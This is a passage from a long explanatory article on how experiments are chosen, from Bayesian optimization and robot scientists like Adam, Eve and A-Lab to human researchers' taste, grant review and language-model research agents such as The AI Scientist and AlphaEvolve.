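Every comparison so far began with people choosing the variables, their ranges and the objective. In the 2020 contest, the organisers also specified which variables the software should search on a logarithmic scale. Ferreira and colleagues extracted their 14 settings automatically from the training code, but set the ranges by hand. The software in the chemists' game lets chemists add what they know about a reaction, its developer told Princeton Chemistry.

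Listing everything to avoid these decisions fails because distances add up across variables. If two settings differ by half a length scale in each of five variables, the correlation between their results is 0.54. With twenty variables, it is 0.08. Almost every candidate is then far from every trial, so the surrogate model has little nearby data to predict from. According to Frazier, the method works comfortably with up to about twenty variables. The team's thirty ideas, treated as on-off switches, exceed that limit and make over a billion possible recipes.

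The limit isn't sharp. TuRBO, the strongest of the ready-made packages in the 2020 contest, searches a small region around the best result and moves that region as results come in. The agent built by Brunzema and colleagues slightly outperformed Ax on a twenty-variable test problem, partly by narrowing the ranges as it went. Searching locally saves trials, but it can miss a better region far away.

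A wrong score does more damage, because the method then searches efficiently for the wrong thing. *La Agente Óptima* (Möller, Bai and colleagues, 2026) describes an example from a real laboratory, where a language-model agent set up and supervised Bayesian optimization. The goal was a mixture of ethanol and a detergent whose droplets would meet a surface at an angle of 65°. The agent's program recorded every failed measurement as 180°, an extremely bad result. The first failure was a mixture with 60% ethanol, which the equipment couldn't make, and the next eight suggestions all stayed below 20% ethanol. Two later failures, caused by a shifted lamp, made some of the most promising mixtures look terrible.

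The agent eventually noticed the mistake and proposed treating failed measurements as missing. The project's best result, 67.8°, came from the highest ethanol content the equipment could produce, so the false scores had been driving the search away from the best region.

Ferreira and colleagues also gave failed trials a very poor score, and this worked well for them. Their trials failed because the settings required too much memory, which is a good reason to avoid similar settings. But if a trial with ethanol fails because a lamp shifted, that is no reason to avoid ethanol. The optimizer receives the same kind of number in both cases, so somebody has to work out why a trial failed before deciding how to score it.

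An objective can also be accurate and still not be what people want. In another of Möller and colleagues' projects, the operator asked for a high yield and environmentally friendlier conditions, and the agent wrote its own formula for the second goal. The best yield was 48.5%. When the operator decided that only yield mattered, three more experiments raised it to 58.8%, with a worse environmental score. Tuning a language model on five-minute runs has a similar weakness, because the settings that produce the best model after five minutes of training may not produce the best one after a month.

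The method gives no warning when a good option is missing from the list. Without CgMe-PPh, the software in the chemists' game would have found the best of the remaining combinations and stopped there. Sometimes the results hint that the options are too limited. In the droplet experiment, the best mixture was at the edge of the allowed range and still missed the target, so the agent concluded that 65° was probably out of reach with those two ingredients and recommended changing them. A list of ligands has no edge, so the results would not give this hint if a ligand were missing.

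An agent that writes code isn't limited to the listed options. Ferreira and colleagues let one rewrite the whole training program, including the design of the model. With Claude Opus 4.6, it reached 0.9770, almost level with the 0.9768 that TPE reached on the 14 listed settings. The extra freedom brought no gain in 24 hours of five-minute runs, but nobody had to choose the variables or their ranges for the agent.

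## Robot laboratories that choose their own experiments

Bayesian optimization searches for the option with the best score, but scientists often run an experiment to find out which of several explanations is true. A yeast culture that fails to grow may rule out half of the explanations for what a gene does. Researchers have written programs that choose experiments for this purpose since the 1980s, and some of these programs now control laboratory robots.

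KEKADA, a program from 1988, modelled how the biochemist Hans Krebs worked in the 1930s. It had no laboratory, so a person typed in the results of each experiment. *Experimentation in Machine Discovery* (Kulkarni and Simon, 1990) explains that the program set an expected range for the result of every experiment. If the expected rate of urea production in liver tissue was between 2 and 10 and the actual rate was 20, the program dropped its current plan and studied the unexpected result.

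KEKADA had a few standard ways of following up a surprise, such as trying to make the effect larger, leaving out one ingredient at a time, or testing related substances. One run began with the surprise that kidney tissue makes ammonia from the amino acid ornithine. KEKADA tested other amino acids and got the same result, except that glutamic acid gave an oddly low yield of another product. After following up that surprise and one more, it found that glutamic acid combines with ammonia to form glutamine, as Krebs had discovered.

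KEKADA could therefore respond to a result its theory had not predicted, which the formulas for the value of information can't do. But its strategies came from records of how scientists had worked, and Kulkarni and Simon acknowledged that it would not make a good experimental scientist in that form. It also switched to each new surprise without keeping its earlier goals, which would waste a lot of time in a laboratory with unreliable measurements.

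### Ruling out hypotheses at the lowest cost

In 2004 Ross King and colleagues presented a "robot scientist" that chose and ran its own experiments on baker's yeast. Its task was to match genes to the enzymes they code for, each of which drives a particular chemical reaction. King, Young and colleagues (2005), in *The Robot Scientist Project*, describe the procedure:

1. The researchers write a logical model of how yeast makes three amino acids that it needs. The model is a map of chemicals and the reactions between them. Yeast grows if the map contains a route from its food to all three amino acids, and otherwise it doesn't.
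2. The program lists hypotheses, each of which links one gene to one enzyme.
3. For each hypothesis, the program works out whether yeast without that gene would grow on a given mixture of nutrients.
4. It picks the experiment with the lowest expected cost of eliminating all the wrong hypotheses.
5. The robot mixes the yeast with the nutrients and measures its growth.
6. The program rules out the hypotheses that conflict with the result and goes back to step 4.

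*Refining Metabolic Network Models in the Robot Scientist Project* (Craven, 2009) gives an example of inferring a gene's function from growth experiments. Yeast without the gene YPR060C doesn't grow on basic food. Adding the chemical chorismate makes no difference, but adding prephenate restores growth. Yeast normally turns chorismate into prephenate, so the missing gene probably codes for the enzyme that does this.

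The rule in step 4 counts the price of an experiment and the price of whatever may have to follow it. If *H* is the set of remaining hypotheses and *T* the set of available experiments, the expected cost is

EC(H, T) = min [Cₜ + p(t) EC(H₊, T − t) + (1 − p(t)) EC(H₋, T − t)]

Here *Cₜ* is the price of experiment *t*, *p(t)* is the probability that the yeast grows, and *H₊* and *H₋* are the hypotheses that would remain after growth or no growth. The minimum is over all the available experiments. Finding the exact answer is NP-hard, so the program estimates the cost of the later experiments as their average price multiplied by

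J = −Σ p(h) ⌊log₂ p(h)⌋

The brackets mean rounding down to a whole number. *J* is Shannon's entropy, adjusted so that each hypothesis takes a whole number of yes-or-no experiments to isolate. The rule thus combines prices with a measure much like Lindley's.

Suppose four hypotheses are equally likely and later experiments cost 190 each on average. Experiment A costs 10 and separates one hypothesis from the other three. Experiment B costs 53 and splits them two against two. A has a 75% chance of leaving three hypotheses, for which *J* is 2, so its expected total cost is 10 + 0.75 × 2 × 190 = 295. B always leaves two, for which *J* is 1, so its expected total cost is 53 + 190 = 243, and the program would choose B. If later experiments cost only 50 each, the totals would be 85 for A and 103 for B, and the program would choose A.

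Nutrient prices mattered in the real test because they varied so much. Aberystwyth University's *Proof of Principle Experiments* lists relative costs from 10 to 9,375 for the nine nutrients. The test covered eight genes, with one or two nutrients added at a time, which made 360 possible experiments. Running them all would have taken more than 180 days, so the researchers allowed five rounds, or about ten days.

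*Functional genomic hypothesis generation and experimentation by a robot scientist* (2004) reports that the robot's method of choosing experiments cost a third as much as always choosing the cheapest experiment and a hundredth as much as choosing at random. The threefold saving is probably the better guide to how well the robot chose, because one in five of the possible experiments used the most expensive nutrient, and a method could save a lot of money over random choice just by avoiding it.

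The researchers also gave the task to nine graduate computer scientists and biologists. In a passage Craven quotes, they reported that the number of rounds needed to reach a given accuracy did not differ significantly between the robot and the best human performance. With only nine people, the test could easily have missed a moderate difference in either direction.

The list of experiments limited what anyone could find out. For five of the eight genes, no selection rule could have narrowed the answer beyond a group of two to four enzymes, because the nutrients needed to tell them apart weren't available.

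### Adam and Eve

The first robot scientist only rediscovered known biology, and a technician had to move its plates in and out of the incubators. Its successor, Adam, looked for new results and needed people only to supply materials and remove waste. In *The Automation of Science*, King, Rowland and colleagues (2009) reported that Adam had generated hypotheses about yeast genes and tested them itself.

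Adam worked on enzymes that biologists knew yeast had but could not match to a gene. It looked up genes for the same enzymes in other species, then searched the yeast genome for similar sequences. Sparkes, Aubrey and colleagues report in *Towards Robot Scientists for autonomous scientific discovery* (2010) that this produced 20 hypotheses about 13 enzymes. Adam tested all 20 and confirmed 12. The researchers checked three of the 12 by hand and found support for another six in earlier literature.

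Adam could start up to 1,000 experiments a day, so it was practical to test every hypothesis on its list. The harder choice came earlier, when the sequence search reduced about 6,000 yeast genes to a few candidates. King and colleagues had calculated that testing every pair of 500 nutrients on every gene would take 1.5 billion experiments, or about 4,000 years even at Adam's pace.

One of Adam's conclusions was wrong. It had predicted that a gene called YIL033C codes for an enzyme that breaks down glutamine, and experiments with 11 nutrients seemed to confirm this. But the gene helps to regulate metabolism, which could explain the same growth patterns. Adam's model didn't include this kind of regulation, so its hypotheses didn't include this explanation. The experiments reasonably tested the hypotheses Adam had, but they couldn't show that one was missing.

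Eve, the next robot, searched for drugs. It predicted how active each untested compound would be and chose those with high predicted activity and high uncertainty, much as the upper confidence bound does. *Cheaper faster drug development validated by the repositioning of drugs* (Williams, Bilsland and colleagues, 2015) tested this method by replaying the results of a full screen of about 14,400 compounds. In one example that weighed the savings from testing fewer compounds against the value of missed drugs, testing between a third and a half of the compounds was best.

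Eve made its best-known finding by testing every compound in a library of about 1,600 drugs and then repeating the promising tests. This identified TNP-470, which other researchers had studied as a cancer drug, as a possible malaria treatment. The compound blocked an enzyme in one malaria parasite at about a thousandth of the concentration needed to block the human version. The result shows the value of Eve's robotics and of the test that people had designed for it, but it isn't evidence of how well Eve chooses experiments.

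### The mobile robotic chemist

In an interview with Robohub, *What I've learned from 25 years of automated science* (2026), King said that Adam tested hypotheses, while Eve optimised a process, as most automated laboratories now do.

*A mobile robotic chemist* (Burger, Maffettone and colleagues, 2020) describes a well-known example, a robot that moved freely around a laboratory, searching for a mixture that would use light to produce hydrogen from water more effectively. A form of Bayesian optimization chose the experiments in batches, and the robot ran 688 of them in eight days. The best mixtures were six times as active as the ones it started with.

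The search space had ten variables. With only three levels for each, there would be 59,049 combinations, and 688 experiments would cover just over 1% of them. The robot learned which ingredients increased hydrogen production and stopped using those that reduced it. But the researchers had chosen this goal and the ten variables, and the robot could not add more variables.

The sixfold gain is also hard to interpret as a measure of the robot's choices, because it compares the final mixtures with the initial ones. Chemists running 688 trials would probably have improved on the initial mixtures too.

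### A-Lab and the dispute over new materials

A-Lab, at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, makes inorganic powders by mixing ingredients and heating them. *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, 2023) originally reported that the lab had made 41 novel compounds out of 58 targets in 17 days. The corrected paper reports 36 out of 57 and no longer presents the compounds as new to science.

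People largely chose the targets. They started with compounds that calculations predicted to be stable but that were missing from a database of known crystal structures. They then excluded compounds that contained radioactive, toxic or very rare elements, or that would react with air. From the 146 that remained, they picked 57 whose ingredients were readily available.

For each target material, one of A-Lab's models proposed up to five sets of ingredients based on published recipes for similar materials, and another suggested a temperature. If none of these recipes gave a yield above 50%, a different algorithm chose what to try next. It first tried the same ingredients at a temperature 300°C lower, mainly to see which compounds formed along the way. It then looked for ingredients that would avoid the unhelpful intermediate steps.

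This is closer to testing an explanation than ordinary optimization, because the cooler experiment helps show why the original recipe failed. For one target, a compound of calcium, iron, phosphorus and oxygen, the algorithm found that the intermediate compounds had almost no tendency to react further. A route through a different intermediate raised the yield by about 70%. The algorithm also recorded 88 reactions between pairs of compounds and used them to predict the results of other recipes, which eliminated up to 80% of the possible experiments for some targets.

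But most of the successes didn't depend on this step. Recipes based on the literature produced 30 of the 36 compounds, and the second algorithm produced the other six. Across all 353 recipes, only 30% produced the target. The 63% success rate partly reflects how easy the targets were to make, and the paper doesn't compare it with results from random recipes or from chemists working on the same targets.

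A-Lab was also limited by the actions its algorithm could choose. Slow reactions accounted for 11 of its 17 failures, but the algorithm could not choose to grind a sample again or heat it for longer. When the researchers reground the failed samples by hand and heated them to higher temperatures, they obtained two more targets.

In *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*, Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024) argued that A-Lab had not discovered new materials. They also criticised its automated analysis of X-ray diffraction, which identifies a compound from the pattern X-rays make when they scatter off it. Different compounds can have very similar patterns, and a powder may contain several compounds.

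Another problem is that the calculations used to select the targets assume each kind of atom has a fixed place in the crystal, but in real materials different atoms often share the same positions. A predicted compound can therefore look new in a database even though chemists already know its disordered form. A-Lab counted either the ordered or the disordered version as a success.

At least one supposedly new compound was already known. In a 2024 abstract on QxMD, Yamamoto, Otsubo and colleagues point out that another group had reported making it in 2003. That group hadn't worked out the compound's structure in detail, which may be why the database search missed it.

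Szymanski and colleagues replied in a 2026 *Author Correction*. They said they had meant that the materials were new to A-Lab's prediction system, "not necessarily new to science". They also reanalysed the X-ray patterns by hand, which confirmed 36 of the 40 successes they re-examined and left four inconclusive. They removed another compound because it had been in the system's training data by mistake.

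The correction largely settles the question of novelty in the critics' favor, but it supports most of A-Lab's identifications. A-Lab could make and correctly identify a target that was not a new material. Its recipe-selection algorithm could not detect this, because its goal was a yield above 50%, whether or not anyone had made the compound before.

The four inconclusive cases are a different kind of failure because they directly affect the choice of experiments. A-Lab stops working on a target once its X-ray analysis indicates that it has made the material. If the analysis is wrong, A-Lab stops too soon and may also record false information about which reactions occurred. Better experiment selection can't compensate for this unless the system can also choose experiments that check its measurements.

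### Moving more of the choices to the machine

Language models have begun to take over some of the decisions that people made in these earlier laboratories. In the 2026 droplet project by Möller and colleagues, people set the target angle and supplied the two ingredients. The agent set up the optimization, chose how to score the results and supervised the search. The Bayesian optimizer still suggested the individual mixtures.

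The agent therefore had some control over the measure, unlike A-Lab's recipe algorithm. But this also gave it more ways to go wrong, since its own program produced the false scores for failed measurements.

King's group is now building Genesis to return to the kind of question Adam studied. Its bioreactors use a continuous flow of nutrients to control how fast microorganisms grow, so that the researchers can learn how yeast cells work internally. People chose this goal, and chose yeast because its cells resemble human cells but are much simpler. King told Robohub that funders generally prefer practical work on human cells.

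Choosing a research question depends on what might be learned over many years, and it is much harder to automate than choosing nutrients for one experiment. King expects AI systems to set research questions eventually, but said in April 2026 that they were not close to doing so. He said they could often generate better ideas than people within a narrow area, but did not yet see the big picture.

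## How human researchers choose, and how well

King compared AI systems with human scientists, but how well people choose experiments is also hard to measure. Psychologists have watched volunteers choose experiments in the laboratory, and sociologists have counted the choices recorded in millions of published papers.

### Searching for an explanation and an experiment

Psychologists often describe discovery as two searches. In Klahr's version, a scientist searches through possible hypotheses and possible experiments, and each search guides the other. Dunbar and Klahr (1988), in *Developmental Differences in Scientific Discovery Processes*, observed both searches using BigTrak, a toy robot tank with a keypad. A user enters instructions such as "forward 5" or "fire 2", and the tank carries them out in order. Twenty university students learned every key except the one marked RPT, and then had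 45 minutes to find out how that key worked.

RPT followed by a number *N* repeats the last *N* instructions once. Seventeen of the students first assumed that *N* was the number of repetitions, and many of the experiments they could run would not have revealed the mistake. The program "forward 1, RPT 1" moves the tank forward twice, which fits almost every hypothesis the students had. "Forward 1, fire 1, right 15, RPT 2" is much more informative, because only the correct hypothesis, among the common ones, predicts that the tank will fire and turn once more and then stop.

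Nineteen of the 20 students found the rule, after an average of 18 programs and 20 minutes. Dunbar and Klahr sorted all 20 by strategy. Thirteen relied mainly on experiments. When their early ideas failed, they varied the program and the number without stating any hypothesis, until they reached an informative combination. The other seven thought of a new role for *N* that fitted the results they already had, and needed fewer experiments.

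In a second study, ten students listed all the hypotheses they could think of before they tried the key, and five listed the correct one. The ten then needed only about six experiments and six minutes on average. Dunbar and Klahr didn't assign students to the two studies at random, but the difference is large enough to suggest that thinking of rival explanations first reduces the number of experiments needed.

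Children were much worse at the original task. Only two of the 22 who tried it found the rule, although 14 were certain that they had. They tended to keep their first idea of what *N* did, and they didn't check new hypotheses against earlier results.

BigTrak is a well-defined problem because every experiment is a short program and the result is easy to see. *A 4-Space Model of Scientific Discovery* (Schunn and Klahr, 1995) added two more searches that scientists have to make, one for a useful way to represent the data and one for a suitable type of experiment. In the BigTrak studies, the psychologists had already done most of both searches for their students.

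### Testing what ought to work

In 1960 the psychologist Peter Wason told people that the numbers 2, 4, 6 fitted a rule, and asked them to find it by proposing other sets of three. Many guessed something like "increasing by 2" and then proposed sets that fitted the guess, such as 6, 8, 10. The answer was always yes, because the actual rule was "increasing numbers". A set that broke the guess, such as 2, 4, 7, would have exposed the mistake. Wason saw this as a habit of seeking confirmation, and many psychologists came to treat it as a basic flaw in human reasoning.

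Klayman and Ha (1987), in *Confirmation, Disconfirmation, and Information in Hypothesis Testing*, argued that it is often sensible to test cases that should have some property if the hypothesis is right, a habit they called the positive test strategy. Suppose 100 out of 1,000 compounds kill a parasite, and a chemist's rule picks out 100 compounds, of which 60 work. The rule wrongly includes 40 compounds and wrongly leaves out another 40. Testing a compound that the rule includes has a 40% chance of revealing a mistake, while testing one of the 900 others has about a 4% chance.

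More generally, if the rule picks out about as many cases as actually have the property, then

chance of error in a positive test ÷ chance of error in a negative test = (1 − *p*) / *p*

where *p* is the share of all cases that have the property. Positive tests are the better way to find mistakes whenever *p* is below a half, and most things that scientists look for are rare.

The strategy fails when the rule being tested is too narrow, as in Wason's task. The chemists who preferred familiar ligands in the reaction game risked the same failure. A chemist who tests only ligands that worked in related reactions may find some that work, but won't learn whether an unusual ligand works better.

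The best test also depends on which mistake is worse. For example, an employer worried about hiring incompetent people should check the applicants who look good, and a doctor worried about missing an infectious disease should check the patients who appear healthy.

People can do much better when someone describes the problem differently. In one version of Wason's task, the experimenter sorted the sets of numbers into two kinds, DAX and MED, instead of calling them right or wrong. The volunteers now had two rules to find, and they ran positive tests of both. They ran even fewer negative tests than usual, but many more of them solved the problem.

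### What biomedical scientists choose

Laboratory tasks have a known answer and last less than an hour. In *Tradition and Innovation in Scientists' Research Strategies* (2013), Foster, Rzhetsky and Evans analysed 6.5 million biomedical abstracts to see what scientists choose over whole careers. They linked two chemicals whenever the same paper mentioned both. A paper could repeat a known link, add a new link between known chemicals or introduce a new chemical.

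Between 1983 and 2008, 85.8% of the links in papers were repeats, 12.4% were new links between known chemicals, and 1.8% involved a new chemical. These shares hardly changed, even though untried links grew from 22 times to 188 times the number of known ones. Most untried links are probably not worth testing, so this growth alone doesn't show that scientists were too cautious. But in the simple model of choice that Foster and colleagues fitted to the data, the preference for known links also rose sharply.

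The riskier papers earned more citations, so a riskier project can be less likely to lead to a paper and still earn as many citations on average as a conservative one. The last column of this table gives the chance of leading to a paper that the riskier projects would need, assuming that a conservative project has an 80% chance.

| Type of project | Average citations in three years | Chance of success needed |
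|---|---|---|
| Repeats known links | 8.38 | 80% |
| Adds a new link | 11.00 | 61% |
| Introduces a new chemical | 12.90 | 52% |

Foster and colleagues thought it unlikely that risky projects succeed this often, but they could not measure the success rate because failed projects left no papers to count. If they are right, a scientist who wants citations should usually choose the conservative project.

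Highly cited papers and papers by future prizewinners tended to be riskier. Foster and colleagues examined about 241,000 papers that winners of 137 prizes had published in the 30 years before the award. These papers introduced new chemicals more often than usual, and those by winners of the most prestigious prizes also added more new links within established subfields. This may reflect good taste, but the prizewinner sample leaves out scientists who took similar risks and failed. Foster and colleagues leave open whether the winners start a larger number of risky projects, have better foresight or are simply luckier.

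*The Innovative Distinctiveness of Prizewinners and their Networks* (2024) covers more than 2,000 prizes. The winners were already more innovative than comparable scientists before they won, and the gap didn't grow afterwards. Winning therefore doesn't seem to have made them innovative, though they may still have been lucky.

Other records also suggest that scientists stay close to what they know. He and Zhang (2009), in *On the Growth of Scientific Knowledge*, traced three decades of discoveries about how yeast genes and proteins interact. Scientists tended to study the important ones earlier, which suggests good judgement. But they also preferred familiar subjects to new ones, which slowed innovation. *The speed of information propagation in the scientific network distorts biomedical research* reports that scientists combined only a small share of the known facts about compounds, genes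 and diseases. They accumulated discoveries faster when the facts were close together in the citation network.

In *Choosing experiments to accelerate collective discovery* (2015), Rzhetsky, Foster and colleagues estimated how much this caution slows discovery. They modelled science as a series of experiments that uncover a network of molecules, and compared the strategies scientists had followed with more efficient ones. Scientists mostly explored around central, important molecules. This probably helped their careers, but more risk and less repetition would have uncovered the network faster, especially in mature fields.

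Research has purposes besides uncovering a network quickly. A tenth paper on an important protein may help patients more than the first paper on an obscure one, and repeating experiments helps catch errors.

### When a good career move is bad for the field

The best experiment for a field can depend on what its other researchers are doing. The philosopher Philip Kitcher showed this in 1990 with models of how scientists divide their labour. Suppose ten laboratories want a better catalyst and can each pursue approach A or B. There is a 60% chance that A can work at all and a 30% chance that B can. If an approach can work, each laboratory that tries it has a 30% chance of success.

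| Laboratories on A | Laboratories on B | Chance that someone succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 58% |
| 8 | 2 | 63% |
| 7 | 3 | 64% |
| 5 | 5 | 62% |

If each laboratory backs the more promising approach, all ten choose A, and the field does worse than it could. Ambition can help, because science usually gives the credit for a discovery to whoever makes it first. In 2003 the philosopher Michael Strevens argued that this priority rule spreads scientists across approaches fairly efficiently. With ten laboratories on A, each has a 5.8% chance of succeeding first, while a laboratory that moves to B alone has a 9% chance. Laboratories gain from moving until two are on B, and the field's chance of success is then close to the best possible.

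But a laboratory that has to publish every year can't rely on a 9% chance. Hiring committees and funders often reward a steady output of papers, which favors the conservative projects that Foster and colleagues found so common. They suggest separating job security from early productivity, as Bell Labs did, or funding scientists instead of projects.

Researchers' approaches may also become too similar because they learn about each other's results too quickly. *Impact of network structure on collective learning* (Brackbill and Centola, 2020) reports 16 competitions in which groups of data scientists worked on statistical modelling problems. Groups consistently found better solutions if their communication networks spread information less efficiently. This is probably because when a good solution reaches everyone at once, they all start improving it and nobody explores alternatives.

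### Would choosing at random work better?

Dubova, Moskvichev and Zollman, in *Against theory-motivated experimentation in science*, question whether scientists should let their theories guide their choice of experiments at all. They simulated groups of five or ten scientists studying an artificial world, in which every observation consisted of 20 or 100 numbers and the observations came from 2, 10 or 30 clusters. In each experiment, a scientist set one of the numbers to a chosen value and measured some or all of the others. Each scientist's theory was a small neural network that compressed the observation into three or six numbers and then tried to reconstruct it.

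The group made 300 observations in total. Dubova and colleagues then measured how badly the theories reconstructed the agents' data and, separately, 10,000 new observations from the whole world. The table shows the difference in error from random choice over about 9,000 simulations, so negative numbers are better.

| Strategy | Where the agent looks next | Error on its own data | Error on the whole world |
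|---|---|---|---|
| Confirmation | Near a result its theory explains well | −433 | +1,228 |
| Disagreement | Near a result on which two agents' theories differ | −405 | +667 |
| Falsification | Near a result its theory explains badly | −276 | +657 |
| Novelty | Far from all its earlier results | +158 | +262 |
| Random | Anywhere | 0 | 0 |

The agents that looked for confirmation seemed to do best when judged by their own data, but their accounts of the world were the least accurate. Theory-driven agents collected observations that were similar to each other, which were easy to explain but gave a misleading picture of the rest of the world. Giving each agent up to 100 random observations to learn from beforehand didn't change the ranking.

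The simulation favors random choice in several ways. The final test covers the whole world, and random experiments give a fairly representative sample of it. Scientists often want something narrower, such as the best catalyst, and random search is poor at finding that, as the 2020 tuning contest showed. Every experiment in the simulation also uses the same amount of resources. The agents start with a complete list of variables, which real scientists usually need some theory to produce.

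The theory-driven strategies are also weak versions of what scientists do. An agent uses its theory only to pick an earlier result, then chooses its next experiment nearby. Unlike King's robot scientists, it never works out what the theory predicts for an experiment that nobody has run. *How much should theories guide learning through experiments?* (2022) gives a more typical example of how scientists use theory, from research on charts. Earlier experiments suggest that people perceive differences in length more accurately than differences in area, so a researcher may predict that charts using length will be easier to read, and then test that prediction. The simulated world also contains only patterns, with no underlying mechanism for a clever experiment to reveal.

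A different simulation, in *Experiment Selection in Meta-Analytic Piecemeal Causal Discovery*, had the opposite result. The task was to find out which variables in a system cause which others. Choosing experiments strategically, even by simple rules, took considerably less work than choosing at random.

The two results are compatible. In the causal task, a program can keep track of all the explanations that are still possible and choose experiments to distinguish between them. The agents in the other study each had a single theory, which was too simple for its world. Dubova and colleagues accept that guided sampling can be faster when its assumptions are right, but warn that it can badly mislead scientists when those assumptions are wrong.

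Dubova and colleagues' finding about the agents' own data is harder to dismiss. A scientist who tests a theory only with experiments that the theory suggested may see no sign that anything is wrong. Dubova and colleagues say the work of Rzhetsky and colleagues has this problem too, because it measures apparent success but draws conclusions about real success.

### How well experts judge projects in advance

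Grant reviewers judge research before anyone does it, so comparing their scores with the results is a rough test of their taste. In 2015 the economists Danielle Li and Leila Agha made this comparison for more than 130,000 projects funded by the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). A score one standard deviation worse was associated with 7% fewer papers, 15% fewer citations and 14% fewer patents, even after Li and Agha accounted for the applicant's record and institution. The reviewers therefore knew something about the quality of the projects that the applicants' records didn't show.

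But the scores are of little help in close decisions. In 2016 Ferric Fang, Anthony Bowen and Arturo Casadevall reanalysed the roughly 100,000 projects that had scored in the top fifth, and found that the scores were poor predictors of which were more productive. Reviewers need to be accurate in this range because the NIH often has money for only the best 10% or 20% of applications.

Reviewers also disagree with each other. In 2018 Elizabeth Pier and colleagues had 43 reviewers assess 25 cancer-research applications using a close copy of the NIH's review process. Two reviewers' scores for the same application were no more alike than scores for two different applications. The NIH had eventually funded all 25, so there were probably no very weak applications that the reviewers could have agreed on.

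Machine learning has better evidence, because its largest conference, NeurIPS, has twice sent some of its submissions to two separate committees. In 2014 the committees disagreed about 26% of 166 papers, compared with the roughly 35% expected if they had accepted the same share at random. More than half of the papers that one committee accepted were rejected by the other. In 2021 the committees disagreed about 23% of 882 papers. These reviewers could see the results, so predicting which projects will work before anyone runs them is presumably harder.

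Rejected papers can still appear elsewhere, so some of the committees' judgements can be checked. Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence, who ran the 2014 experiment, later looked up what had happened to the submissions. Reviewers' scores had no correlation with later citations among accepted papers, but higher scores went with more citations among rejected ones. The reviewers could apparently recognise weak papers but not rank the good ones.

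Projects that are refused a grant usually never happen, so Li and Agha could compare funded projects only with each other. If reviewers consistently reject a certain kind of good idea, data on funded projects can't show it. A funder could find out by funding some rejected projects at random, but it would be spending money against its reviewers' advice.

### How researchers say they choose, and how they learn

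One of the machine-learning researchers Owen interviewed in 2024 said that picking a topic matters so much because the rest of the project follows from it. The researcher added that at that stage there is little to go on except first principles.

Another researcher tries to design experiments with two distinct possible outcomes, each supporting a different hypothesis. The first robot scientist chose its yeast experiments in much the same way. When a large model does something odd, a third researcher tries to reproduce it in the simplest possible example. But one interviewee pointed out that some methods that work on large models had never worked on small ones, so a researcher who relies on small trials could reject them.

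One of Owen's more sceptical interviewees thought researchers need to write their own code when they try something new. Writing it shows them every decision the experiment depends on, and they can return to those decisions when a result looks wrong. If this is right, people who leave the coding to agents may get worse at interpreting results and choosing what to run next. Eight interviews can't establish that, and agents have taken over far more of the coding since 2024.

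Researchers who advise newcomers often compare acquiring taste to training a model on very little data. Somebody who runs five small experiments a week sees about 250 results a year, which is enough to get better at designing them. The same person may finish only one project a year, so even after a decade they may not know whether they choose projects well. In the example of the team with the H100, half of the ideas chosen with good taste helped, compared with a fifth of those chosen at random. With those odds, a researcher who chooses ten projects at random has a 12% chance of at least four successes, while one with good taste has a 38% chance of four or fewer.

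The usual advice is to get more feedback from other people. A student can guess what a supervisor will say about an idea before asking, and then find out why if the guess was wrong. Students can also read the methods of a paper and predict its results, or write down why they expect a project to work and reread the note after the project ends. Each of these takes minutes or weeks instead of years.

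But the faster feedback has its own biases. Students who learn from a supervisor's opinion learn what the supervisor would choose, including the supervisor's mistakes, and published papers mainly report experiments that worked. Researchers also tend to become confident before they develop good judgement, so their certainty about a project is weak evidence that it will succeed.

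## How research agents built on language models decide what to run

The software in the chemists' game chose among 1,728 reactions that people had listed, whereas a research agent built on a language model has to come up with its own experiments. It can propose a new training recipe in seconds, but running one may take hours, so it also has to choose which proposals to run. The language model writes the proposals, and developers have mostly added simple rules for choosing among them.

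An agent can reach a good final result even with a poor rule for choosing experiments. If trials are quick to run and a computer can score each one, the agent can try hundreds of mediocre ideas and keep the best. Researchers can find out what the rule adds by replacing it with random choice and comparing the results.

### Searching a tree of experiments

The AI Scientist, from the Japanese company Sakana AI, was one of the first systems to automate research from the idea to the written paper. In the 2024 preprint, people gave it a working program to start from. A language model suggested changes and rated each one for interest, novelty and feasibility. The system then ran up to five rounds of experiments on an idea, revising its plan after each round.

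A later version, which the 2026 publication also covers, can go back and try a different path. It searches a tree in which each node is a program together with its results:

1. The language model writes several programs for a first experiment.
2. The system runs them and records their scores and errors.
3. It picks a node to build on, usually the best so far, but sometimes one that crashed and needs repair.
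4. The language model writes a modified version of that program.
5. The system runs the new version, adds it to the tree and returns to step 3 until the budget runs out.

A language model also judges which node is best, using the scores and plots. *What Does It Take to Be a Good AI Research Agent?* (Audran-Reiss, Armengol-Estapé et al., 2025) credits this version with the first fully AI-generated paper to pass peer review. The review was for a workshop, and Sakana's researchers chose which three papers to submit.

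The quality of the system's own choices is harder to assess. It uses a language model to review its papers, and Smith (2026), in *The Little Scientist*, warns that such a reviewer shares the biases of the model that wrote them. *Ground, Iterate, Trace* (2026) tested the idea stage separately, using GPT-5.4. The ideas from this stage were highly feasible but less original than those of any other method in the comparison.

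Always building on the best node is called greedy search, and it can spend the whole budget on one approach. Some agents use Monte Carlo tree search instead, which typically picks the branch with the highest value of

average score + c √(ln N / n)

Here *n* is the number of visits to the branch, *N* is the number of visits to its parent, and *c* sets how much the agent explores. Like the upper confidence bound in Bayesian optimization, the formula gives a bonus to options the agent has little information about.

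### Evolving scored programs

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in 2025, maintains a population of programs. People supply a starting program and an evaluator that scores any program automatically. The system repeatedly picks some earlier programs, favoring a mix of high scores and variety, and prompts a language model to improve on them. It then scores and stores the new program. It divides the programs into separate populations, called islands, so that variants of one early success don't replace all the others.

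As Smith reports, AlphaEvolve matched or beat the best known solutions to about 75% of more than 50 mathematical problems and set new records on about 20%. One record was the first improvement in 56 years to a method for multiplying 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers. Sakana's ShinkaEvolve, a successor, is designed to use fewer trials. It rejects programs that are too similar to earlier ones and treats the choice of which language model to use next as a bandit problem.

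*Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (Gideoni, Risi and Gal, 2026) compares such systems with two much simpler methods. One asks the language model for many independent programs and keeps the best. The other shows the model randomly chosen earlier programs that ran without crashing, whatever their scores, and asks for new ones. The table shows how often each simple method did at least as well as the more complex system.

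| Task and complex system | Independent programs | Random earlier programs |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematical bounds (ShinkaEvolve) | 4 of 9 | 6 of 9 |
| Machine-learning competitions (AIDE, a greedy tree search) | 2 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
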